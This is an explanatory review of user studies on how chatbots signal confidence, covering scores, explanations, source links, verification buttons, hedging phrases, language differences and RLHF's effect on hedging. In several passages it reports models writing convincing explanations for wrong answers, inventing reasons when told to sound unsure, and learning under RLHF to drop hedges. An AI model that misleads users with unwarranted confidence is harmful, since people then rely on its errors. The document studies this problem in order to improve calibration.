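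A gap of that size may not change which answers a user should accept. Suppose 90% of high-confidence answers and 75% of low-confidence answers are right. A user whose only alternative is to guess should accept both kinds. But a user with time to check ten answers would find on average two or three errors by checking low-confidence ones, and only one by checking high-confidence ones. The label is therefore most useful for deciding what to check, which is how several of the interviewees expected to use it.

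A percentage can imply more precision than a model may be able to provide. If a question has four possible answers and only one can be right, their probabilities should add up to 100%. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), when each option was presented as the model's own answer, the average total ranged from 198% to 315%, depending on the method. An "85%" taken straight from such a model is not a probability in the ordinary sense. The title of *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests that the number could also be read as a sign of whether the model will stand by its answer or abstain.

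In *Confidence percentages are theater* (2026), the software company Unless describes business tools that put "87%" or a green "high confidence" bar beside an answer. It argues that such figures are decoration until someone has measured them against results. This is an opinion piece from a company with its own product to sell, and it doesn't show how common the practice is. The large consumer chatbots mostly rely on general warnings.

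Guidelines collected in *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advise designers to find out what their confidence values mean before deciding how to present them. They also recommend turning the values into familiar categories or, where possible, suggested actions. "Check this dose with a pharmacist" is harder to misunderstand than "30% confident". The guidelines make an exception where people expect numbers.

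### Showing the spread of possible answers

A single score also leaves out the other possible answers. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that chat hides too much, because a model assigns probabilities to many possible responses and the user sees only one. They call for "probabilistic disclosure", which could mean showing a range of confidence or several lines of reasoning. In support, they cite the finding by Steyvers and colleagues that people overestimate a model's accuracy when they can't see its confidence.

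The case for showing users a model's alternative answers is strongest when users can see from them what to check. Suppose a model asked ten times for a drug's starting dose answers 100 mg six times and 500 mg four times. A label of "60% confident" would suggest caution, but a user who saw both doses would also know what to ask a pharmacist. The same display could mislead users when several answers are acceptable, since a model can give ten different suggestions for a birthday present without any of them being wrong.

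In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) tested a simple version with 19 people at a university, showing them either one answer from GPT-4 or ten answers to the same question. They found no significant effect on trust, though a study this small could easily have missed one. In interviews, some participants took agreement between the answers as a sign of reliability. But one thought differing answers showed how much the model knew, the opposite of what the display was meant to convey.

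Agreement can also mislead users. One question asked which of three people had an elder brother. Eight of the ten answers in one display first named Keira, although she was the oldest child in her family.

Showing more of a model's reasoning can change what people check without making them more accurate. Villavicencio and colleagues gave one group a diagram of the arguments for and against each answer, with an uncertainty score for every argument. This group clicked on source links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information, and searched the web less often. They were almost as accurate (65% against 66%), so the diagram saved some effort without a clear loss. It may also have made people think the checking was already done, as a high-confidence label did for one of Warren's interviewees.

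Hu and colleagues accept that users need not always see a model's uncertainty. Software could use it to trigger a search, a clarifying question, an abstention or human review. They argue that developers must obtain reliable confidence estimates before they can present them well. The experiments support this order, because people can learn to use informative scores but gain little from poor ones. Automatic use would spare users from interpreting a percentage, but it also depends on scores that separate right answers from wrong ones. If 75% of low-confidence answers were right, as in the example above, a person reviewing 100 of them would find 75 that needed no correction.

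## Explanations and links to sources

Users depend less on a confidence score if they can judge an answer for themselves. To do that, they need the reasons for the answer or a link to the evidence, and many chatbots now provide both. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested the two separately and found that they affect reliance differently.

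An explanation here means the supporting details a chatbot gives for its answer, such as population figures or the steps of a calculation. These details may not describe how the model arrived at the answer, though 9 of the 16 people in the researchers' first study assumed to some degree that they did.

### Sixteen people thinking aloud

In that study, people thought aloud while using ChatGPT (running GPT-4o at the time) to answer a general factual question, a question about health or law, and a mathematics problem. They could send as many messages as they liked but could not search the web themselves. When ChatGPT's first answer was right, participants ended up agreeing with it in 33 of 34 cases. When it was wrong, they ended up agreeing in 9 of 13 cases, and they were about as confident in those wrong answers as in the right ones.

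Participants then repeated the questions with follow-up prompts, such as "Explain step by step" or "I think you are wrong. Try again". They changed only 3 of 47 answers, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

Checking sources seemed more useful. In 11 cases across both rounds, people gave the right answer although ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of these they had checked sources. In one problem, people had to work out how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with every square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and a participant who had accepted its answer noticed the mistake after looking at the sources. But in 4 of the 30 cases where people checked sources, they still agreed with a wrong answer.

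### An experiment with explanations and links

Kim and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Participants answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They had help from "Theta", a fictional chatbot whose responses the researchers had prepared with GPT-4o and the AI search engine Perplexity. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, half included a paragraph of explanation, and half included three links. Each person saw all eight combinations of these features once. They could open the links but not search the web, and they never learned whether an answer was right.

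| | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

In the first row, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answer usually seemed more plausible. Participants also saw Theta's answer before giving their own, so some of those who agreed would have given the same answer without help. Because the researchers assigned the explanations and links at random, the differences between rows are more informative than the percentages themselves.

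On average, explanations raised agreement with Theta's right answers by about 9 points and with its wrong answers by about 7. Links raised agreement with right answers by about 4 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by about 8. Links therefore made reliance more appropriate, while explanations mostly made people agree with Theta more.

Agreeing with a chatbot more often helps users when the chatbot is usually right. If the same effects held for a model that was right 90% of the time, explanations would raise the share of correct final answers by about 7 percentage points and links by about 4. Kim and colleagues note that adding an explanation to the links can improve accuracy when a model's answers are much more accurate than its users' own. By their figures, the combination leads to more correct answers than links alone if the model is right more than about 57% of the time, assuming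 people would treat a more accurate chatbot the same way.

### Why explanations help wrong answers too

Participants rated how well each response justified its answer. Responses with an explanation but no links scored about the same whether the answer was right (5.52 out of 7) or wrong (5.51). The researchers had asked GPT-4o to explain why a given answer was correct, and it wrote a fluent paragraph for both right and wrong answers. A reader who doesn't know the subject can judge only whether an explanation is clear and detailed, and both kinds were.

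Some people also treated the presence of an explanation as a sign of reliability. Afterwards, 28 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it gave no explanation. This was a poor rule, because the researchers had removed explanations from both right and wrong answers.

The reasoning some models write before answering can have the same effect. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people could not verify an AI's solutions. Both this reasoning and explanations written after the answer led people to accept more answers, right or wrong. Only one format, which the paper calls "dual explanation", helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

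### Explanations that contradict the answer

An explanation can also reveal a mistake. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which make the share just under half. People agreed with 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations and 69.7% of those with self-contradictory ones (p = .002). The second figure is still high, since a careful reader could have rejected those answers without opening a link.

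These contradictions arose by chance in the explanations for three questions, and people may have doubted those answers for other reasons. Chen and colleagues varied contradictions deliberately, so their experiment is better evidence that contradictions make people doubt an answer.

In Kim and colleagues' materials, unlike in that experiment, only wrong answers came with contradictions, so a contradiction reliably signaled a mistake. The researchers suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions, which would help people who don't read closely. This highlighting would not help with the other nine wrong explanations, which were consistent.

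### Who opened the links

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one for each of the four answers that had them. Participants opened links about as often for right answers (27%) as for wrong ones (25%).

In a study where people had access to both a chatbot and web search, Yazan (2026) found that whether they verified the chatbot's answers depended mainly on the user. Some checked in every situation, others trusted the chatbot by default, and over-reliance persisted. People who consulted additional AI sources tended to be more accurate, but those who used traditional web search did not.

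When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them and 19.5% for those who had no links. The people who opened links may have been more careful to begin with, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit of reading them. These people still gave wrong final answers nearly two thirds of the time, although the sources were real, relevant and generally accurate.

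The gap between 24.2% and 19.5% is harder to explain, because it concerns people who didn't read the sources. It accounts for almost half of the links' overall benefit on wrong answers. It may be due to chance, or people may have thought harder when they could see there was something to check.

Links also made people more confident when Theta was wrong. When Theta gave no explanation, links raised people's average confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. Some of the increase was justified because more people answered correctly, but 68% still gave the wrong answer.

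### Lower trust without less reliance

When a chatbot links to a whole article, the user still has to find the relevant sentence. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes software meant to make checking easier. It splits both a chatbot's answer and the research papers behind it into individual claims, then matches them. Users can see which claims in the answer the papers support, and which relevant claims from the papers are missing from the answer.

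The researchers tested PaperTrail with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each participant edited two drafts of about 300 words that Google's Gemini had written. One draft compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of those papers against likely criticism. Participants used PaperTrail for one draft and a simpler interface for the other, which showed the source passage when they clicked a highlighted sentence.

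People trusted the language model less after using PaperTrail (3.68 out of 7, compared with 4.22), a difference of 0.44 standard deviations (p = .015). The researchers measured reliance by how much of the draft people left unchanged, where 1 means no edits. The average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it (p = .313). The trust scores alone would suggest that PaperTrail made people more cautious, but people kept about as much of the AI's text with it as without it.

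Participants' comments suggest why their doubts did not lead to more editing. The researchers advised them to spend about 20 minutes on each task, and PaperTrail took around 90 seconds to respond to a new question. One participant reported relying on the AI more because time was short. Another did not believe everything it said but thought it was "close enough to complete the task at hand". Checking and rewriting a technical draft also takes more time and effort than lowering a trust rating.

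How well a trust rating predicts behaviour can also depend on the interface. With the simpler interface, people who trusted the model more tended to edit less (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail the correlation was only 0.06. Both figures are imprecise because the sample was small.

For the same reason, the study can't rule out an effect on reliance. With 26 people, a comparison of this kind has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.57 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect on trust. The measure also gives the same score to someone who confirmed that every claim was correct and left the draft alone as to someone who never read it. The researchers did not assess whether the edited drafts were more accurate, so the study doesn't show whether reliance became more or less appropriate.

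### Buttons and reminders to check

Another approach is to prompt people to check. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, had 477 people put a question to an AI health assistant that always replied with misinformation, including a claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy. The assistant was either more or less conversational. It also came with one of four verification options:

- no way to check the answer
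- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect
- a button that people could click to check the answer
- a button that they had to click before continuing.

People found the more conversational assistant more credible. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a Penn State news article about the study, reports that nearly half of participants checked the information when they had the choice. Only people who clicked a button found the information less credible, and seeing the icon alone did not have this effect.

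People who choose to check may already be more sceptical, so there was good reason to include a button that everyone had to click. The main limitation is that every answer was false, so a tool that made people doubt everything would have looked as successful as one that helped them spot mistakes. The researchers also measured how credible people found the information, and the PaperTrail results show that such ratings may not predict what people do.

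Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, tested a gentler reminder with 200 people aged 60 or over in mainland China. Everyone saw screenshots of a chatbot's answers to two questions, one about an everyday service or travel decision and one about sleep and tiredness. Half of the participants also saw labels such as "authoritative source A" below each answer, along with a note that the answer might be incomplete and that they should check authoritative sources or consult a professional where appropriate.

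| | Plain screenshots | With labels and note |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to verify (1 to 7) | 4.41 | 4.72 |
| Intention to rely on the answer (1 to 7) | 5.03 | 4.97 |
| Opened a panel of source information | 27% | 42% |

The difference in intention to verify is statistically clear, but the difference in intention to rely is not. The difference in opening the panel may also be due to chance after adjustment for group differences such as education (p = .07). People may have said they would verify because the note had just told them to. Opening the panel is some evidence of behaviour, but it is a weak substitute for real checking because the panel contained only a short neutral text and the labels did not lead to real sources.

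More importantly, all the chatbot's answers in Yu and colleagues' study were correct, so the study can't show whether the reminder would help people reject mistakes. The study reports better "trust calibration", but it measures this as the intention to rely minus the intention to verify, with both put on a common scale. That index improves whenever people say they will check more, even if every answer is correct.

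### When a link can correct a mistake

A source can correct a mistake only if the user opens it and the text is relevant to the claim. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, examined both conditions in a 2025 pilot study with six people. Participants answered trivia questions with a customized version of ChatGPT that was wrong half the time. Half of its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure". Independently of this wording, half of the answers linked to a page that supported them, and the rest linked to an unrelated page.

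People opened the link for 70% of the answers that expressed uncertainty and 30% of the others. After opening it, they accepted 57.8% of the answers with a supporting page and 16.1% of those with an unrelated one. But an unrelated page doesn't show that an answer is wrong, and half of the answers were right, so people probably rejected some correct answers because the page was unrelated.

Overall, people accepted 60% of the answers with a supporting page and 55% of those with an unrelated one. For these totals to fit the rates after checking, people who didn't open the link must have accepted almost every answer with an unrelated page but only about 62% of those with a supporting page. This is puzzling, because they hadn't seen either page. With six participants, the results are best treated as an idea for a larger experiment.

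People seem to open sources even less often in ordinary use. In a user study of several chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that people checked references most with ChatGPT, but even there they clicked on only about 12% of occasions and hovered over a reference on about 22%. Participants were mostly satisfied, even with systems whose references were less accurate. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found in records of real searches that only 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary, led to a click on a source cited in it. Few people need to verify a cinema's opening hours, so a low rate isn't necessarily a problem, but it leaves little chance of finding a serious mistake.

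Users who do open a source may not find support for the claim. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search tools, reports several audits from 2026. Xu and colleagues judged about 11% of 98,020 individual claims to be insufficiently supported, so an answer with ten claims would contain about one such claim on average. Vykopal and colleagues found that 71% to 86% of cited sources were credible, depending on the assistant and the topic. Allaham and Diakopoulos found that software could not retrieve 27% of the addresses because the pages were inaccessible, removed or not text.

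The benefit of links depends on how often users check them, and a rough calculation shows by how much. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who opened a link corrected about 17 more wrong answers in every 100 than people who had no links. If users opened links for 12% of wrong answers and benefited as much, they would correct about 2 more in every 100. If they opened links for 1%, they would correct fewer than 1 more in 500. Sohn and colleagues observed a checking rate of 70% after "I'm not sure". At that rate, users would correct about 12 more in every 100, but only if the model expressed uncertainty whenever it was wrong.

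## Wording that matches the model's confidence

Many users never open a source, but they do read the answer, so a chatbot can express doubt there. It could write "I'm not sure" when the model's confidence is low and "I'm sure" when it is high. Steyvers and colleagues tested this with 301 people in the United States (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). They also found that the model's own confidence was a much better guide to the accuracy of its answers than people's judgments based on its ordinary wording. In a news release from UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers called this "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

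### How the researchers read a model's confidence

If a model answers a multiple-choice question with just a letter, the token probabilities of the letters show how it divides its confidence among the options. Steyvers and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 exam questions from MMLU, each with four options, and recorded these probabilities. They then rescaled the four values to add up to one:

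$$p_k = \frac{q_k}{q_A + q_B + q_C + q_D}$$

Here $q_k$ is the probability of the letter $k$. If a model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.40, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, its confidence in A is 0.40 divided by 0.80, or 50%. A letter has no synonyms that could take probability away from it, unlike the words in the highlighting experiments.

Trivia questions have no lettered options, so the researchers had a model answer each question in a few words and then asked it whether that answer was true or false. Its confidence was the probability it gave to "true", rescaled in the same way. The paper calls this model GPT-4o, but its methods section names the smaller GPT-4o mini.

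In a separate step, each model wrote an explanation of its answer. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with these explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They did not see the model's confidence, and most had no special knowledge of the subjects, so they had to judge mainly by the text.

### The discrimination gap and the calibration gap

The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.751 for GPT-3.5, 0.746 for PaLM 2 and 0.781 for GPT-4o mini. The AUCs for people reading the explanations were 0.589, 0.602 and 0.592, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap.

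The calibration gap is the corresponding difference in expected calibration error (ECE). It was large for GPT-3.5 (0.264 for people, 0.104 for the model) and PaLM 2 (0.291 against 0.154), but small for GPT-4o mini (0.165 against 0.141). On the exam questions, people were poorly calibrated mainly because they overestimated the models' accuracy.

The choice of questions explains some of this overestimation. The researchers wanted to cover all levels of model confidence, so they included an unusually large share of questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a broader sample of trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of those in the experiment. Someone with an accurate idea of its usual performance would therefore have overestimated its accuracy in the experiment. The discrimination gap does not have this problem, because the AUC ignores how high or low a person's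 estimates are overall.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's explanations don't reflect its uncertainty, but tested neither. People who rate answers during training may prefer detailed, convincing ones, which would train the model to write that way. Or, once a model has committed to an answer, it may continue with text that fits that answer.

### Three phrases and two cutoffs

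In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations that began by saying they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Each came in three lengths: a long explanation, a short one, and a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". The 179 participants saw one of these nine versions per question, chosen without regard to the model's actual confidence.

People's estimates followed the wording closely and were lowest for "not sure" and highest for "sure". As in the experiments on explanations, longer text also made people more confident in answers, whether or not the answers were right. For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for long explanations, 34 for short ones, and about 9 for bare statements. People were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones when explanations were longer. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57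 with bare statements, a difference that could be due to chance.

The remedy is to choose the wording by comparing the model's confidence $p$ with two cutoffs:

$$\text{wording} = \begin{cases} \text{“not sure”} & \text{if } p \le \theta_1 \\ \text{“somewhat sure”} & \text{if } \theta_1 < p \le \theta_2 \\ \text{“sure”} & \text{if } p > \theta_2 \end{cases}$$

For GPT-3.5, the cutoffs were 65% and 75%, so an answer with 50% confidence would begin with "I am not sure", one with 70% with "I am somewhat sure", and one with 90% with "I am sure".

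Nobody in the study used a chatbot that followed this rule. The researchers simulated it afterwards by keeping only the estimates for which a participant had happened to see the wording the rule would have chosen. With three kinds of wording, that was about a third of the estimates. These are the results:

| | Model's confidence | People, usual wording | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
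| **AUC (higher is better)** | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.592 | 0.689 |
| **ECE (lower is better)** | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |

Both gaps narrowed for all three models. The rise in AUC is the more important result because people had overestimated the models' accuracy, so even a general warning could have improved their calibration without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

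The simulation probably overstates the benefit somewhat, because the researchers chose the cutoffs that gave the best results on the same data they used to measure the benefit. Averaged over all the cutoffs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649, which would close about 37% of the discrimination gap, compared with 65% for the best cutoffs. But the average includes some cutoffs that no developer would choose, so sensible cutoffs picked in advance might do better.

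Participants saw "I am sure" on low-confidence answers and "I am not sure" on high-confidence ones, so it is also unclear how people would respond to a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence. They might learn to take the wording more seriously, or they might stop noticing it.

The method of producing the doubtful explanations was also flawed, because asking the models to explain why they were unsure could lead them to make up reasons. In one question, two carts collide and stick together, and the correct answer is that they then have the same velocity. When told to be unsure, GPT-3.5 wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A shorter version of the explanation ended by naming a different option as the correct answer. A bare "I am not sure" would avoid this problem. A further experiment with 81 people,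 in which the models rewrote their usual explanations to sound more or less sure, gave similar results to the second experiment (AUCs of 0.678 for GPT-3.5 and 0.689 for PaLM 2).

### Can a newer model choose its own wording?

The rule requires access to token probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their commercial models. It also requires two prompts, one to read the confidence and another to write the explanation. It would be simpler to ask the model to word its answer with suitable confidence from the start.

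Hedges such as "I think" or "probably" are not yet well calibrated, at least in small and medium-sized models. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) tested 23 open models from five families, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities of the answer letters were better calibrated than the models' own hedges. The letter probabilities were also better calibrated when the models only answered than when they also had to put their confidence into words, with an average expected calibration error (lower is better) of 0.11 compared with 0.28. This supports reading the confidence from the probabilities first and writing the text afterwards.

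The advantage disappeared when the models answered in free text. For these answers, the average word probability had an ECE of 0.54, compared with 0.49 for hedges, and both are poor. A developer would need something better than word probabilities, such as the true-or-false question used for the trivia answers, or would have to train the model to report its chance of being right.

### A doubtful answer may still be the best guess

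In the exam experiments, participants also chose their own answer after judging the model's. They got 51% right with GPT-3.5, which was right 52% of the time, and 45% right with PaLM 2, which was right 47% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues found that participants were no more accurate in cases where the wording matched the model's confidence.

Participants chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. Participants had some sense of which answers to doubt, since the models were less accurate than usual on those questions.

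If a model's confidence is accurate, a user who knows nothing about the subject should keep its answer to a four-option question, even when that confidence is low. Suppose the model is 40% confident in option B. The other three options share the remaining 60%, so a user who picks one of them at random has a 20% chance of being right. In general, if the model's confidence in its answer is $p$, a random alternative is right with probability $(1-p)/3$. That is higher than $p$ only if $p$ is below 25%, and the model's confidence in its top choice among four options can't be that low.

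Like the lessons about GPT-3.5's weak subjects, wording that expresses doubt helps only people who can do something other than guess, such as look up the answer. The researchers told participants to choose an option using their own knowledge and the model's response, so the experiment could show that people recognized doubtful answers, but not what they would normally do about them.

### Hedges when people can search for a better answer

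In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), some of whom later tested the fictional chatbot Theta, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they wanted. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. Half of these answers were wrong.

One group saw the answers without hedges. In the other two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems like..."). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

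| | Gave the AI's answer | Gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and increased accuracy. Impersonal hedges changed both in the same direction, but not significantly. Kim and colleagues conclude that the perspective matters, but the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly from each other on either measure. Within each group, agreement was lower for hedged answers than for unhedged ones, but the drop was larger with impersonal hedges (14 points, significant) than with first-person hedges (6 points, not significant). The clearest difference between the two kinds was in willingness to use the system again, which was lower among people who saw first-person hedges (2.91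 out of 5, compared with 3.36 for impersonal hedges).

In an exploratory analysis, the researchers looked at right and wrong AI answers separately. The last column is the first percentage minus the second:

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First-person group** | | | |
| Answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 35.8 |
| Answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41.2 |
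| **Impersonal group** | | | |
| Answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 27.6 |
| Answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31.1 |

Hedges reduced over-reliance more than they increased under-reliance. They contained no information about which answers were wrong, but they could prompt people to check. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. A hedge can improve people's answers by prompting such checks, even though matched wording did not improve them in the exam experiments.

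First-person hedges made decisions 3.0 points worse when the answer was right and 8.4 points better when it was wrong. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, adding such a hedge would improve decisions on average when the answer has more than about a 26% chance of being wrong. For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 43%. Both thresholds are rough estimates, but they show why hedges should depend on the model's confidence.

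People without the AI were the most accurate and the fastest, which reflects how unreliable this AI was. When it was right, people who saw its unhedged answers got 88.5% of questions right, compared with 77.9% for people without it. When it was wrong, they got 33.0% right, compared with 64.7% without it. If these rates held for a better system, its unhedged answers would improve people's accuracy once it was right more than about 75% of the time.

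A hedge at the start of an answer casts doubt on all of it. When Villavicencio and colleagues marked individual words as uncertain instead, people agreed with the AI more often overall, perhaps because the unmarked words looked more certain.

### Politeness, earlier answers and the subject

Matching wording to the model's confidence assumes that people respond to a phrase in much the same way wherever it appears. *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in nine studies with 450 people. An earlier version, *Rel-A.I.* (2024), reports three experiments with 50 people each.

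In those experiments, participants played a trivia game with several AI agents. They saw a question and the beginning of the agent's response, such as "I'm certain it's...", but never the answer, so they had to judge by the wording and the question. They could rely on the hidden answer, gaining points if it was right and losing points if it was wrong, or say they would look it up later, for no points.

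In one experiment, people relied on an agent 95% of the time when it expressed strong certainty, about 10% of the time when it expressed uncertainty, and roughly half the time when it used moderate phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's...". They relied on the moderate phrases about 5 percentage points less often if the agent otherwise sounded certain than if it otherwise sounded unsure, perhaps because "I'm pretty sure" sounds doubtful after several answers that begin with "I'm certain".

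The subject also affected people's responses. They relied on moderate phrases 58.5% of the time for college mathematics and 49.6% for law. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because people still think of computers as good at calculation. If a developer used one wording rule for all subjects, people would therefore respond somewhat differently in each, even if the model's confidence were equally accurate across them.

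The best-known result, reported in the 2025 abstract, is that polite phrases such as "I'm happy to help!" make people see a model as more competent and rely on it 30% more. In the 2024 version of the paper, adding a greeting increased reliance by only 1.7% on average, and by 2.9% for "I'm happy to help!". The 30% in that version is a difference between groups of users who perceived the polite agent's competence differently. People who thought an agent was more competent relied on it more, but this doesn't show that the greeting caused most of the difference. The later version includes more studies, but the earlier figures are a good reason to doubt that a polite opening alone has such a large effect.

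### The same phrase for different readers

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, used the same kind of game to compare languages. For each of French, German and Japanese, they recruited 45 people who also spoke English, and each person played in both languages. Separately, they prompted GPT-4o to express its confidence while answering exam questions, and measured how often its most confident answers were wrong. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of how often people would rely on a wrong answer when the model sounded certain:

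| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on confident wording | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Confident answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Estimated over-reliance | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The estimate is highest for Japanese, but it leaves out how often the model sounded certain. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions were weak hedges, so it gave fewer confident answers than in German, where 53% were confident. Rathi and colleagues found that people also relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English, so the extra hedging may not protect Japanese speakers. Where hedging is a normal part of polite speech, a hedge may be a weaker sign of doubt.

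Terranova and colleagues had 7 to 10 speakers of each of seven languages read answers with various hedges and give a range for how confident the AI seemed. Individual ranges were wide, averaging 22 to 29 percentage points depending on the language. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher figures than others for expressions of low certainty, and Japanese speakers gave lower figures for expressions of high certainty.

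The Japanese results seem to conflict, because people in the trivia game relied on confident wording more in Japanese than in English. The two studies used different phrases and small groups of people, which may fully explain the conflict. But they also measured different things, and a reader can think an AI sounds only fairly sure and still rely on it.

Readers of the same language also disagree about what these words mean. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how models express doubt, cites studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. People also read the same phrase as a higher probability when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one, so "you probably have a cold" may suggest a higher probability than "you probably have a tropical disease."

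One phrase can't convey the same probability to everyone, but it may not have to. Suppose one reader takes "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to mean 30%, 60% and 90%, and another takes them to mean 50%, 70% and 95%. At least one of them must be miscalibrated, but both rank the phrases in the same order. If they judge only by the wording, they will be equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

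Some evidence suggests that people agree on which wording conveys more confidence. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) notes that people rank "possible" consistently relative to other expressions, although some take it to mean almost 0% and others almost 50%. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants agreed moderately about which combinations of wording and length deserved more confidence. The average correlation between two participants was about 0.55 for the exam questions and 0.34 for the trivia questions.

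Agreement on the order is enough for comparing answers, but not always for deciding what to do. If both readers in the example check every answer they think is less than 65% likely to be right, only the first will check an answer marked "somewhat sure". Developers can reduce such differences by choosing phrases according to how people usually read them. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) does this by using average interpretations of 35 expressions to match hedges to a model's confidence. An average won't fit every reader, so when a decision depends on a particular level of risk, it may be safer to tell people what to check.

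## Training a model on how listeners react to its answers

Instead of using a rule to pick "sure" or "not sure", a developer could change how the model usually writes by training it to produce answers that leave readers neither too confident nor too doubtful. This would have to undo a way of writing that ordinary training seems to strengthen.

### How human feedback discourages hedging

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn a language model into a chatbot. Annotators see two responses to the same request and choose the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. If annotators tend to reject hedged answers, the chatbot can raise its score by leaving hedges out, even when it is likely to be wrong.

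*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3 and Llama 2 models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Before RLHF, the models generally used more hedges than expressions of certainty, and afterwards the pattern reversed. An open reward model also penalized hedges. On questions about capital cities, its average score was 4.03 for plain answers, 0.82 for answers with phrases like "I'm certain", and −1.86 for hedged answers.

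Zhou and colleagues describe annotators' choices as showing a bias against uncertainty rather than towards certainty. In four datasets used to train the reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). In direct comparisons, annotators chose hedged texts less often than either plain or certain-sounding ones.

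Users take a plain answer as a confident one. When 25 people saw only the beginnings of answers, they relied on plain ones nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on those that expressed certainty.

However, the counts don't prove that annotators dislike hedging. Models may hedge more when they are wrong, so annotators who preferred correct answers would also reject more hedged ones. When Zhou and colleagues gave nine models exam questions, 32% of hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of answers that expressed certainty.

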